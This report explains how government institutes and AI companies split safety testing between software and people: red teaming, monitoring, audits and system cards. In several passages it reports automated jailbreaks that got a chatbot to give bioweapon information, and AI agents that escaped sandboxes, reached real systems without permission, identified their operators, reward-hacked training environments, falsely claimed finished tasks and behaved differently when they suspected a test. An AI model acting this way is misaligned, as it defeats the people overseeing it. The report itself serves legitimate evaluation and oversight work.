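Teams need reliable software and enough computing power to run this many tests. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a guide to its own setup. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes five layers, called Evaluate, Isolate, Connect, Run and Scale. Each layer removes some routine work, but people still have to make the important decisions.

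Evaluate is the layer that runs and scores the tests. It includes Inspect, the institute's free testing software, and a collection of more than 200 ready-made tests. Researchers can run the same test on models from different companies and get detailed logs without writing a new program each time. Apollo Research, which also evaluates models, tried Inspect for three months and then dropped its own system. But the ready-made tests mostly cover public benchmarks in areas such as coding and reasoning. Specialists still have to write confidential tests for biological weapons or serious cyberattacks, and people still have to interpret the scores.

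Isolate contains the model during a test so that it can't harm other systems when it runs untrusted code. Staff can choose from existing containment tools instead of building one for every test, but people still decide how much containment each test needs. In its account of these tools, UK AISI expected senior managers and technical leads to discuss this case by case. They can misjudge how much is needed. In April 2026 the institute reported that an AI agent inside one of its contained environments had identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed part of its research history.

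Connect manages the link between researchers and the companies whose models they use, recording requests and controlling spending. Staff still have to negotiate access by asking the developer for a version with fewer safeguards, permission to train the model further, and a promise not to log the test questions. They also need to talk regularly with the developer's own testers, who know the model best.

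The Run platform gives each researcher a computer, data and computing power in one place, so new staff can begin work without setting up their own systems. Engineers have to keep the platform secure, and in 2026 they spent two weeks using AI models to look for security weaknesses in a test copy of it. The AI Security Institute's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that the models found several real problems. One model used less than £150 of tokens to discover a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other people's data.

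In the same exercise, asking a model to read the source code was the easiest automated method to start because it needed almost no preparation. But it took more human time than letting an agent attack the platform by itself or having a security researcher direct the model step by step. It produced the largest number of serious warnings, but many of the problems were minor or impossible to exploit, and the most experienced engineers had to sort through them. This was a single exercise, and the institute published no figures for hours. A model-testing team could have the same problem, because specialists in Tier 2 have to spend time on every false alarm from Tier 1.

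Scale provides enough computing power to run the largest open-weight models on the institute's own systems. Staff can test these models without asking the developer for access, and they can see how much the models change with further training. They still have to choose which models are worth the cost and do the elicitation themselves.

### How the red team works

UK AISI's red team uses people and software together, often in the same session. The New York Times described four of the team's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. They first asked in different ways. When the chatbot refused, they used their own program to send it thousands of automated prompts. The chatbot eventually gave them the information. The newspaper withheld the chatbot's name for safety reasons.

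The program can try far more wordings than a person could. The experts choose what to ask for and can tell whether an answer would help an attacker or only sounds convincing. They can also notice when a model nearly complies and return to that approach. The institute has automated more of this work since 2024. In February 2026 it announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended models.

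People also decide how open-ended the search should be. The institute's 2024 account described two approaches. In scenario-based probing, experts test whether the model helps with specific steps of a plan, such as the stages of a particular crime. In goal-based probing, they start with a broad aim, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model can get. A program can easily repeat a fixed scenario with different wording, but an open-ended search needs more judgement because nobody knows in advance which steps will matter.

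The red team's results are useful to developers but hard to turn into a measure of safety. In 2026 the team bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking advice. The team had spent years developing its methods, so an ordinary criminal might need much longer, though a well-funded group could be faster. After an exercise like this, the institute tells the company what it found, and the company tries to fix the problem and reports back. The red team is therefore both a tester and an adviser, and the public usually doesn't learn exactly what went wrong.

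### Sharing the work between institutes

The American centre, CAISI, relies more openly on people outside its staff. According to NIST, experts from across the US government may take part in its evaluations, and they regularly give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. This probably gives a small centre specialist knowledge that it couldn't afford to hire. CAISI can also test models in classified environments, which lets testers use secret information about real threats, though they may then be unable to publish the results. NIST's announcement also confirms the total of more than 40 evaluations, but it doesn't describe any stages or say how long the tests took, so it is impossible to tell how CAISI divides its time between automated and manual tests.

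The two institutes have worked together since April 2024, when they agreed to test models jointly, share access and research, and exchange staff. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results in November and December 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its hacking skills trailed those of the leading closed American models.

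Two institutes can save time by dividing the subjects, for example with one testing hacking and the other biology. They can also run the same tests separately and compare the results, which saves no time but may reveal mistakes. In the worked example above, a partner that took over half of the Tier 1 tests would free 12 team-weeks, enough for three more Tier 3 tests. Sharing the work this way would require the developers to give both institutes access and let them share the results, which is easier with a model anyone can download, like Kimi K3, than with an unreleased one.

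Larger groups have focused on improving testing methods. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute reported on an international exercise that tested how AI agents handle sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. NAAIMES, the international network of government testing bodies, met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on shared good practice. Joint exercises can show whether two teams get the same score from the same test, but they add little testing capacity in the weeks before a launch.

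Sharing software probably saves more time. UK AISI helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research adopt the containment tools it built for its own agent evaluations, and METR has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect. Each organisation can spend less time on programming and more on writing tests and studying results. But if a fault in the shared software stops models from completing a task, several institutes could report the same low score and appear to confirm each other's results.

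## Testing teams and testing rules inside AI companies

A government institute usually gets a new model late and for a short time. The company that trains the model can test it from the start, knows how it built the model, and can run as many tests as its computers allow. But the company also decides when to release the model, and long tests cost it money, so its written rules matter. They determine which tests staff run on every model, when specialists get involved, and who can stop a release.

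### OpenAI's automated tests and "deep dives"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage: biological and chemical ability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI defines two levels for each. At the High level, a model makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by giving novices meaningful help to make a known biological weapon. At the Critical level, it creates a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert develop a weapon comparable to the worst known diseases.

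OpenAI uses two forms of test to find out whether a model has reached a given level. "Scalable evaluations" are automated, and every covered model goes through them before release. Staff decide in advance which score on each test would suggest that the model may have reached the level. "Deep dives" are slower and check the automated results. They can include expert red teaming, consultations with specialists, laboratory studies and tests by outside groups.

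| Stage | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring ability | Runs the scalable evaluations on every covered model | Write the tests and set the threshold scores |
| Checking the result | Little | Carry out deep dives, periodically or on request |
| Deciding what the result means | Nothing | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, makes a recommendation |
| Deciding on release | Nothing | Company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision |

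Automated tests depend on earlier human work. In biology, for example, specialists wrote OpenAI's tests, which follow the five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to its release. Some of the questions are about fixing laboratory procedures that have gone wrong.

Staff then put the scores into a report for the Safety Advisory Group. Suppose they set a threshold of 60 per cent on one of these tests. If a model scores 45 per cent, the group may conclude that it is below the High level and recommend nothing more. If it scores 70 per cent, the group can treat it as High at once and require safeguards, or ask for a deep dive first.

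OpenAI starts with quick automated tests, as UK AISI does in its three-tier scheme. It also sets scores in advance, which UK AISI had named only as a long-term aim. OpenAI's scheme is narrower in that it ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a model distilled (trained to imitate a larger model) or fine-tuned from one below the High level, unless staff have reason to suspect a significant jump in ability.

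### What a low score can settle

OpenAI accepts that any single round of elicitation gives a minimum estimate of a model's ability, because better methods may bring out more later. A model that scores 45 per cent, for example, might reach 60 per cent after another month of work on prompts and tools. Yet OpenAI's rules allow the Safety Advisory Group to clear a model on automated results alone, which is hard to reconcile with treating those results as a minimum.

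OpenAI takes several steps to avoid underestimating what a model can do. It tests with the most powerful settings and the best available scaffolds, and uses a version of the model that almost never refuses. If it plans to publish a model's weights, which would let anyone train the model further, it should try such training itself. If it suspects that a model is deliberately underperforming, it can replace the measured score with a cautious upper limit. It also reassesses its tests as elicitation methods improve, and the periodic deep dives should show whether the automated tests are missing something.

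OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, also argues that a low score on some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level, even though a high score doesn't prove that it has. This makes sense when the test is much easier than the dangerous task. A model that can't answer basic questions about growing a virus is unlikely to guide a novice through the whole process.

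The argument no longer works once a model passes the easy tests. Experts are then usually needed to find out whether the model could help with the real task. Automation probably saves the most work on weaker models, which clearly couldn't help with the task, and the least on the strongest ones. OpenAI has sometimes avoided this problem by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

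### Which OpenAI rules apply now

OpenAI wrote in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it would keep using the older *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach to the most serious risks, including where that approach goes beyond the law. Both frameworks start with automated tests for every covered model and then use expert evidence to check the findings.

The 2026 document covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also adds two risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, for which OpenAI's methods are less developed. The company regards its levels for manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. For loss of control, it considers only the part about AI self-improvement past the exploratory stage.

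OpenAI's model Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking ability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments. On 1 September, after more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold.

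The slower work therefore took another 25 days, but OpenAI acted before it was finished, requiring monitoring from 7 August whenever Astra used tools. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any model reached the Critical level, but the September announcement still directed readers to its page about the April 2025 version. In August the company had promised a revision that would bring its newer safeguards together.

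By November OpenAI had added more steps. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Part of the testing at these stages is automated in a new way, with teams of OpenAI's strongest models continuously trying to break out of its research systems so that staff can see whether the barriers would hold.

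### Who does the testing at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for assessing whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and how to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

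The two accounts agree that different senior people are responsible for each subject, but disagree about whether these people still form a team. Constantin, who had not asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job but that no single team now had the whole picture. That criticism may be too strong, since the people responsible for all three subjects report to one person and the Safety Advisory Group still receives the results. But specialists in separate teams could more easily miss a danger that combines subjects, such as a model that uses its hacking skill to get around the limits on its own training.

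The published rules don't show how large the testing teams are. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names several roles, including a head of safety systems and a head of preparedness, but gives no staff numbers. This makes it hard to judge OpenAI's promise of expert deep dives, because a group of five biologists and a group of fifty could work under the same rules.

### Who answers the alarms

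People also have to respond when software detects a problem during a test. OpenAI expanded this monitoring after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had previously focused on training runs and internal use of its best models, and did not monitor every run that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as its Sol models.

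The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. If they find a possible problem, they pass it to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless those teams establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the run.

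Under this rule, uncertainty leads to a pause, so staff don't have to prove that something is wrong. That would be difficult in half an hour if the run had already lasted many hours. But the two periods together could let a harmful action continue for about an hour. The monitoring also uses a lot of computing, equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use to produce their output.

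Anthropic found that people can misjudge automated alarms. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for succeeding. These tasks, called environments, are much like automated tests. If the scoring has a loophole, the model can get the reward by cheating, and it may then learn to cheat elsewhere.

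Anthropic's automated checks had grown from a handful of detectors to a review of every environment before and during training. A person had to rule on each environment they flagged. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than the system could vet them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month to rebuild the system. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use during that time and put them back only after someone had fixed them.

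Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training longer than necessary. The company has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It also wants its automated checks to be more precise, which suggests that actual false alarms were part of the problem. Reviewers who see many false alarms have some reason to distrust the next flag, so adding automated checks can create more work for people and make them worse at it.

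Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside testing. It then built a detector that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic told Axios that it had paused some training environments to gain time for live monitoring and stronger containment (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). At the end of August, some high-risk environments were still on hold until a person could review them.

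The one staffing figure Anthropic gave was for the roughly 150 product engineers it moved to security, reliability and privacy work earlier in 2026. Some researchers also switched to safeguards and security. The figure isn't the size of a testing team, since most of the moves were temporary and the engineers were strengthening Anthropic's own systems. But the moves show how many people a developer can reassign when it decides that something is urgent, a number comparable to UK AISI's whole technical staff.

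In a 2025 paper on its experience with more than 100 AI products, Microsoft's red team described using its own software to send large numbers of attacks and test more widely. It still wanted people to judge answers in specialised subjects such as medicine and cybersecurity, notice problems that depend on language or culture, and assess how a response might affect a distressed user. These tasks require judging what an answer means, so sending more automated attacks does not replace them.

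### Testing time and OpenAI's case for automation

*OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before release but gave testers only days for its new model o3. People involved told the newspaper that they lacked resources and that the tests had become less thorough. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, outside testers were working to the same short deadlines as OpenAI's own staff.

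OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Days after the newspaper's story, OpenAI published the *Preparedness Framework*, which gave more frequent releases as a reason to rely on scalable evaluations. OpenAI said it could now improve models with less new training than before.

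The reply is plausible for the tests that software runs, but much of the criticism was about other work. OpenAI had promised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, that require custom data, further training of the model and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run these tests only on older and less capable models. Faster automated tests don't replace that work, though they might free some staff to do it.

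Evidence from before 2025 supports the claim that testing once took months. More than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries had access to successive versions of GPT-4o for several months before its release, according to OpenAI's answers in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Each person could have worked only a few days in that time, so the testers' total hours may have fallen by less than the length of the testing period. If OpenAI published the number of expert hours it spent on GPT-4o and on o3, outsiders could check whether automation had replaced routine work or careful work.

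The newspaper's sources also objected to testing checkpoints, which are versions of a model that the company saves during development. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test a checkpoint and release a different version. OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The objection also applies to the pre-release snapshots that UK AISI sometimes tests.

In 2026 OpenAI slowed work on at least its strongest models, pausing some training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. In November it wrote that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Experts may not have more time to examine each model, though, because some of the delay came from having to move training and testing to more secure systems before restarting them.

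Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The firm has an interest in longer and deeper access, but its main argument is still good. A model can do harm inside the company developing it months before any customer uses it, and a test in the final week comes too late to prevent that.

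Neither the measurement chapter of the *Preparedness Framework* nor the *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a minimum number of days for testing. Every six months, OpenAI has to decide whether to update the legally required risk reports on its most capable models, but it need not update one if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. That exception saves staff from revising a report that will soon be out of date, but if releases come quickly enough, a company could keep moving on to the next model without returning to what it has learned about the current one.

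### Hired experts and outside firms

OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it released the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes three ways the company now works with outsiders. Some organisations run their own evaluations, others review OpenAI's methods, and individual specialists try the model on real tasks from their fields. Only the outside evaluations give OpenAI measurements that its own staff didn't produce. A methodology review can show that a test is badly designed, and a specialist may notice something that nobody thought to test.

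OpenAI's planning shapes most of what its red teamers find. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes how staff decide which risks matter, recruit people who know about them, choose which version of the model they receive, and prepare the software and instructions. Red teamers who get an early model without safeguards can discover what it is able to do, but they can't find gaps in protections that OpenAI hasn't added yet. Those who get the finished product can look for these gaps, but the safeguards may prevent them from seeing everything the model is able to do. OpenAI therefore sometimes gives red teamers several versions.

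Commercial firms do some of this work. ControlPlane, a security company, says in *OpenAI*, an account on its own site, that it red teamed GPT-4o, o3-mini and two OpenAI agents that can use websites. A security firm can bring skills that a developer needs for only a few weeks at a time. But it wants to be hired again, and its public account of the work is also advertising.

Outside testers have not been free to publish everything they find. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that results from red teaming before a release were confidential or needed its approval. It had the final say on what went into a system card, though it showed testers any summary of their work before publishing it. Confidentiality can be necessary, for example when a report would teach readers how to get round a safeguard. But the same rule would let a company leave out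 an embarrassing result, and readers couldn't tell why it had been left out.

OpenAI also doesn't have to use outsiders for every model, though its automated tests are mandatory. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, it works with outside evaluators if it decides that a release needs deeper testing and if outside evaluation is "available and feasible". The 2026 document says only that OpenAI "may" seek advice from external experts.

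Anthropic changed its rules for outsiders in August 2026, because the accidents it had disclosed took place in another organisation's test environment. It had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new conditions. Every organisation that tests such models with reduced protections against hacking has to commit to these practices:

- The test runs in a sealed environment without internet access by default, and testers check this before each evaluation.
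- Before the real test, the model itself tries to break out under close human supervision. It has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Testers confirm that the task can be solved, because a model that faces an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it.
- The prompt states what the model may and may not do, and an automated monitor watches the run, alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model goes beyond those limits.

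These rules make outside tests safer, but they add to the work people do before the software starts. A small evaluator may have to spend days checking an environment for a test that runs in a few hours. Anthropic ideally wants evaluators to test the sealed environment at length, because an evaluation can involve thousands of runs and a rare failure could appear in any of them.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

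In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would work with its internal systems. Two of them will have staff on site for a fixed period. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone could detect it.

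Transluce, a research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the tests' scope and quality. Of the four projects, this one comes closest to checking how well OpenAI's automated tests work. METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment (whether models behave as their developer intends) and one of monitoring, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help find faults during training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it will be acting partly as a contractor.

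Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Several researchers think the company has offered much less. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thinks those conversations are important because employees can point out what an assessor has missed.

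OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Apollo Research did obtain the right to publicly describe the conditions it worked under. This improves on the 2025 terms because readers will at least learn the limits on the work, even if they can't see everything Apollo Research saw.

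More time on site could also change how the assessors work. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another organisation had six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

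## What system cards show was done by machine and by hand

Assessors inside a company can look at its records for a few weeks or months. Everyone else depends mainly on system cards, which report results by risk area. Readers can also go through a card and ask whether software or a person produced each result.

Anthropic publishes long system cards, such as the 319-page one for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It released version 5.2 of both models on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone. Meta (2026) published a report on Muse Spark 1.1 in July, and OpenAI published a card for GPT-6 Astra in September. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page offers "simple, structured overviews", including one for Gemini 4 Argon that Google updated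 on 13 October 2026. Google covers severe risks in separate documents, such as its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

| Risk area | Work by software | Work by people | Outsiders | Human effort in the main findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Runs and scores question sets | Experts work on two scenarios with Mythos 5.2, and graders mark their reports | UK AISI tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025 | Partial: 16 participants per scenario, 16-hour limit |
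| Cyber | Checks whether Mythos 5.2 can find 1,829 known flaws again | Specialists test GPT-6 Astra, and Mozilla's engineers use Mythos 5.2 on Firefox | UK AISI (GPT-6 Astra), Mozilla, an unnamed security firm | No hours |
| Alignment | Runs behavioural audits, escape tests and monitoring of staff use | Write scenarios, report odd behaviour, read some transcripts | METR (Mythos 5.2), Apollo Research (Muse Spark) | Numbers of scenarios, but no number of transcripts read |
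| Safeguards | Replays old attacks, composes new ones, watches live traffic | Red team by hand | OpenAI's outside jailbreak testers, Anthropic's bug bounty | No hours |

The last column covers only the main findings, and the detailed chapters of a long card may contain a few more figures. The table combines four companies, so any one company may not have done everything listed in a row.

### Biology: experts working against a time limit

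Human work is easiest to see in biology. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asked experts to work with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Each scenario had 16 participants and a 16-hour limit, and graders marked the resulting reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that participants would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the bacteriophage participants and 14 of the rare-earth participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model.

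At eight hours per working day, 15 days is 120 hours, or seven and a half times the limit. That would be a large saving, but it is an estimate, not a measurement like those from a human uplift study, because participants who have only done the task with the model's help have to guess how they would have managed alone.

The graders also found that no report from this or any earlier exercise had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited only loosely relevant research and overestimated how new its ideas were. These observations matter more than the hours saved, because they help explain why Anthropic decided the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for help with novel weapons. A question set with an answer key would probably not have revealed them. Some teams had trouble with the software around the model, so the exercise may have understated what the model could do.

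The participants worked at most 512 hours in total, or about 13 weeks of work for one person. Each of the two scenarios had 16 people working for up to 16 hours. The total excludes the time spent designing the scenarios, recruiting the participants and grading the reports.

People then had to decide what the results meant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 explained that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. Choosing which weaknesses disqualify a model is a judgement. Mowshowitz agreed with the outcome for Mythos 5.2 but complained that he could not tell what score would have changed it.

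### Hacking: known flaws and new ones

Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test, in which a model looks for security flaws that researchers have already published, was mostly automated. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent of 1,829 flaws, against 81.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Because the flaws are already public, a program can score the test, but the model may also have read about some of them during training.

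People provided the evidence about previously unknown flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its measures of vulnerability discovery compared with Mythos 5.1. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it had tried had missed one in six of the Mythos bugs the firm confirmed. Anthropic chose which organisations to quote, so these statements are weaker evidence than results from a test with fixed rules. Still, they describe real software, and somebody had to check that the bugs existed.

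eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI also combined automated benchmarks with expert-led testing of the model. In one assessment, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and linked them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. To judge the danger, a reader would need to know how much the experts helped, because a model that chooses the target and works out the attack alone is more dangerous than one that needs a specialist to steer it away from dead ends.

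Human review can also change a score that looks entirely automated. Mythos 5.2 completed 341 of the 869 tasks in the ExploitGym test, or 39 per cent, but Mowshowitz notes that some of the tasks have no solution. If only 600 could be solved, for example, the model's score would be 57 per cent. Someone has to study the failed tasks to find out how many were solvable.

### Safeguards: storing human work in software

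Once an expert finds a jailbreak, software can repeat it as a test on every later model. OpenAI used these repeat tests, called regression tests, to check that GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks from previous rounds. It also ran new rounds of automated red teaming with its latest attacking models, and its staff and outsiders looked for jailbreaks. In its shorter safety overview, OpenAI adds that some of the harder test requests came from real use and from human red teamers.

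Some results that a company describes as automated therefore depend on human work from months or years before. Reusing that work makes the results cheaper to produce, but they also go out of date. If OpenAI has trained a model to resist the attacks in its collection, a perfect score shows that the training worked on those attacks and gives less information about new ones. Attacking models can look for new attacks, but they may share habits that a human attacker doesn't have.

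Meta tests its models against thousands of scenarios, and tracks and tries to reduce how often attacks succeed. Because it accepts that no evaluation covers everything, it also uses automated systems to look for unexpected problems in live traffic. Automation is sensible here because people could not read all the conversations, but monitoring finds a problem only after a user has encountered or caused it.

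Anthropic's results for Opus 5.5 show why a single safeguard score can mislead. The model gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal drugs and similar substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. Someone has to decide whether the improvement makes up for the declines. Anthropic also temporarily left a wider margin against jailbreaks, which blocks more harmless requests, while it worked to make its filters more accurate.

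Software can easily count blocked requests, but it can't easily judge whether they should have been blocked. Help Net Security reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1. This is an improvement only if the requests it no longer blocked were harmless. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. Mowshowitz suspects that on some of the harmlessness tests, Fable 5.2 was often right and the marking rubric was wrong.

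Anthropic has also paid outsiders to look for weaknesses. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 covers external red teaming and a live bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws. A bounty can attract skilled people the company wouldn't have thought to hire. If nobody claims it, the safeguards may be strong, or few skilled people may have tried.

### Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, step by step

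Anthropic's broadest alignment test is its automated behavioural audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an independent summary, gives the most precise figures for its size, about 1,150 scenarios and 2,300 sessions for each model. These are the figures usually reported for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. They are somewhat uncertain because the summary isn't Anthropic's own and gives the same numbers for every model, although the company has revised its assessments several times.

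Staff first write the scenarios by hand. A scenario briefly describes a situation, such as this invented one: "The model does the accounts for a freight company, and a manager wants it to change the dates on some invoices before an audit." The writer chooses the temptation and decides roughly what would count as bad behaviour. If nobody thinks of a kind of misbehaviour, the audit will find it only by luck.

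An investigator model then turns the description into a conversation. It writes the tested model's instructions, plays the manager, and makes up the accounting software's output. It can also write the beginning of the tested model's reply, to see whether the model continues the bad behavior or corrects itself. If the tested model refuses to change the dates, the investigator can go back several messages and try a friendlier manager or a more urgent deadline, so one session can contain dozens of attempts. The 2,300 sessions cover 1,150 scenarios, an average of two sessions per scenario.

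A separate judge model reads the result and scores the tested model on about 30 aspects of its behaviour, covering safety, honesty, character, and anything that might interfere with the evaluation. In the invoice scenario, a model that changed the dates and told the auditor it had done so would score badly for helping with fraud and well for honesty. One audit produces about 69,000 scores (2,300 × 30), which Anthropic averages to compare models.

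Staff then read some of the transcripts. Reading all 2,300 at ten minutes each would take one person about 383 hours, or roughly ten working weeks, and many would need longer. Staff would naturally start with the sessions that the judge scored worst, but this would reveal only its false alarms and not the cases it missed.

Suppose 20 of the 2,300 sessions contain a serious lie and the judge catches 15. Staff read those 15 and 100 of the other sessions, picked at random. The random sample has only about a one-in-five chance of including any of the five lies the judge missed. Staff would have to read many more sessions to show reliably that the judge was missing a quarter of the lies.

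The audit's size helps it detect rare behaviour. If a model does something in one session out of every thousand, 2,300 independent sessions have about a 90 per cent chance of showing it at least once. Sessions from the same scenario are not fully independent, so the true chance is somewhat lower. The rate also applies only to situations the investigator invented. Customers may put the model in much less dramatic or much stranger situations, and they use it far more than 2,300 times.

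### What the audit can compare

The scores are most useful for comparing one Claude model with another. In July 2026 Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model so far on the audit. In September it reported that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5 overall but better than Mythos 5. On the separate scores, Mythos 5.1 helped with misuse more readily than Opus 5 and was quicker to believe users who claimed, without proof, to have permission. But it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

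Whether that makes a model better depends on its use. A company that lets a model work unsupervised on its files for a day may care most about false claims that a task is finished, while one that offers the model to the public may care more about misuse. An overall score combines these, and people have to choose how much each one counts.

Anthropic now also relies on tests that suit agents better. For Mythos 5.2 it ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. That leaves people far fewer cases to read, about 56 for Mythos 5.2 compared with about 700 for Mythos 5. Opus 5.5 scored 3.3 per cent, a difference of only three or four scenarios from Mythos 5.2, which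 is too small to distinguish the two models.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model stays in the sandbox because it thinks it is being watched, its low escape rate is weak evidence of what it would do if it thought it was unobserved. Repeating the test would not help, so Anthropic also uses evidence such as reviews of internal transcripts and research into what happens inside the model.

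### Evidence from real work

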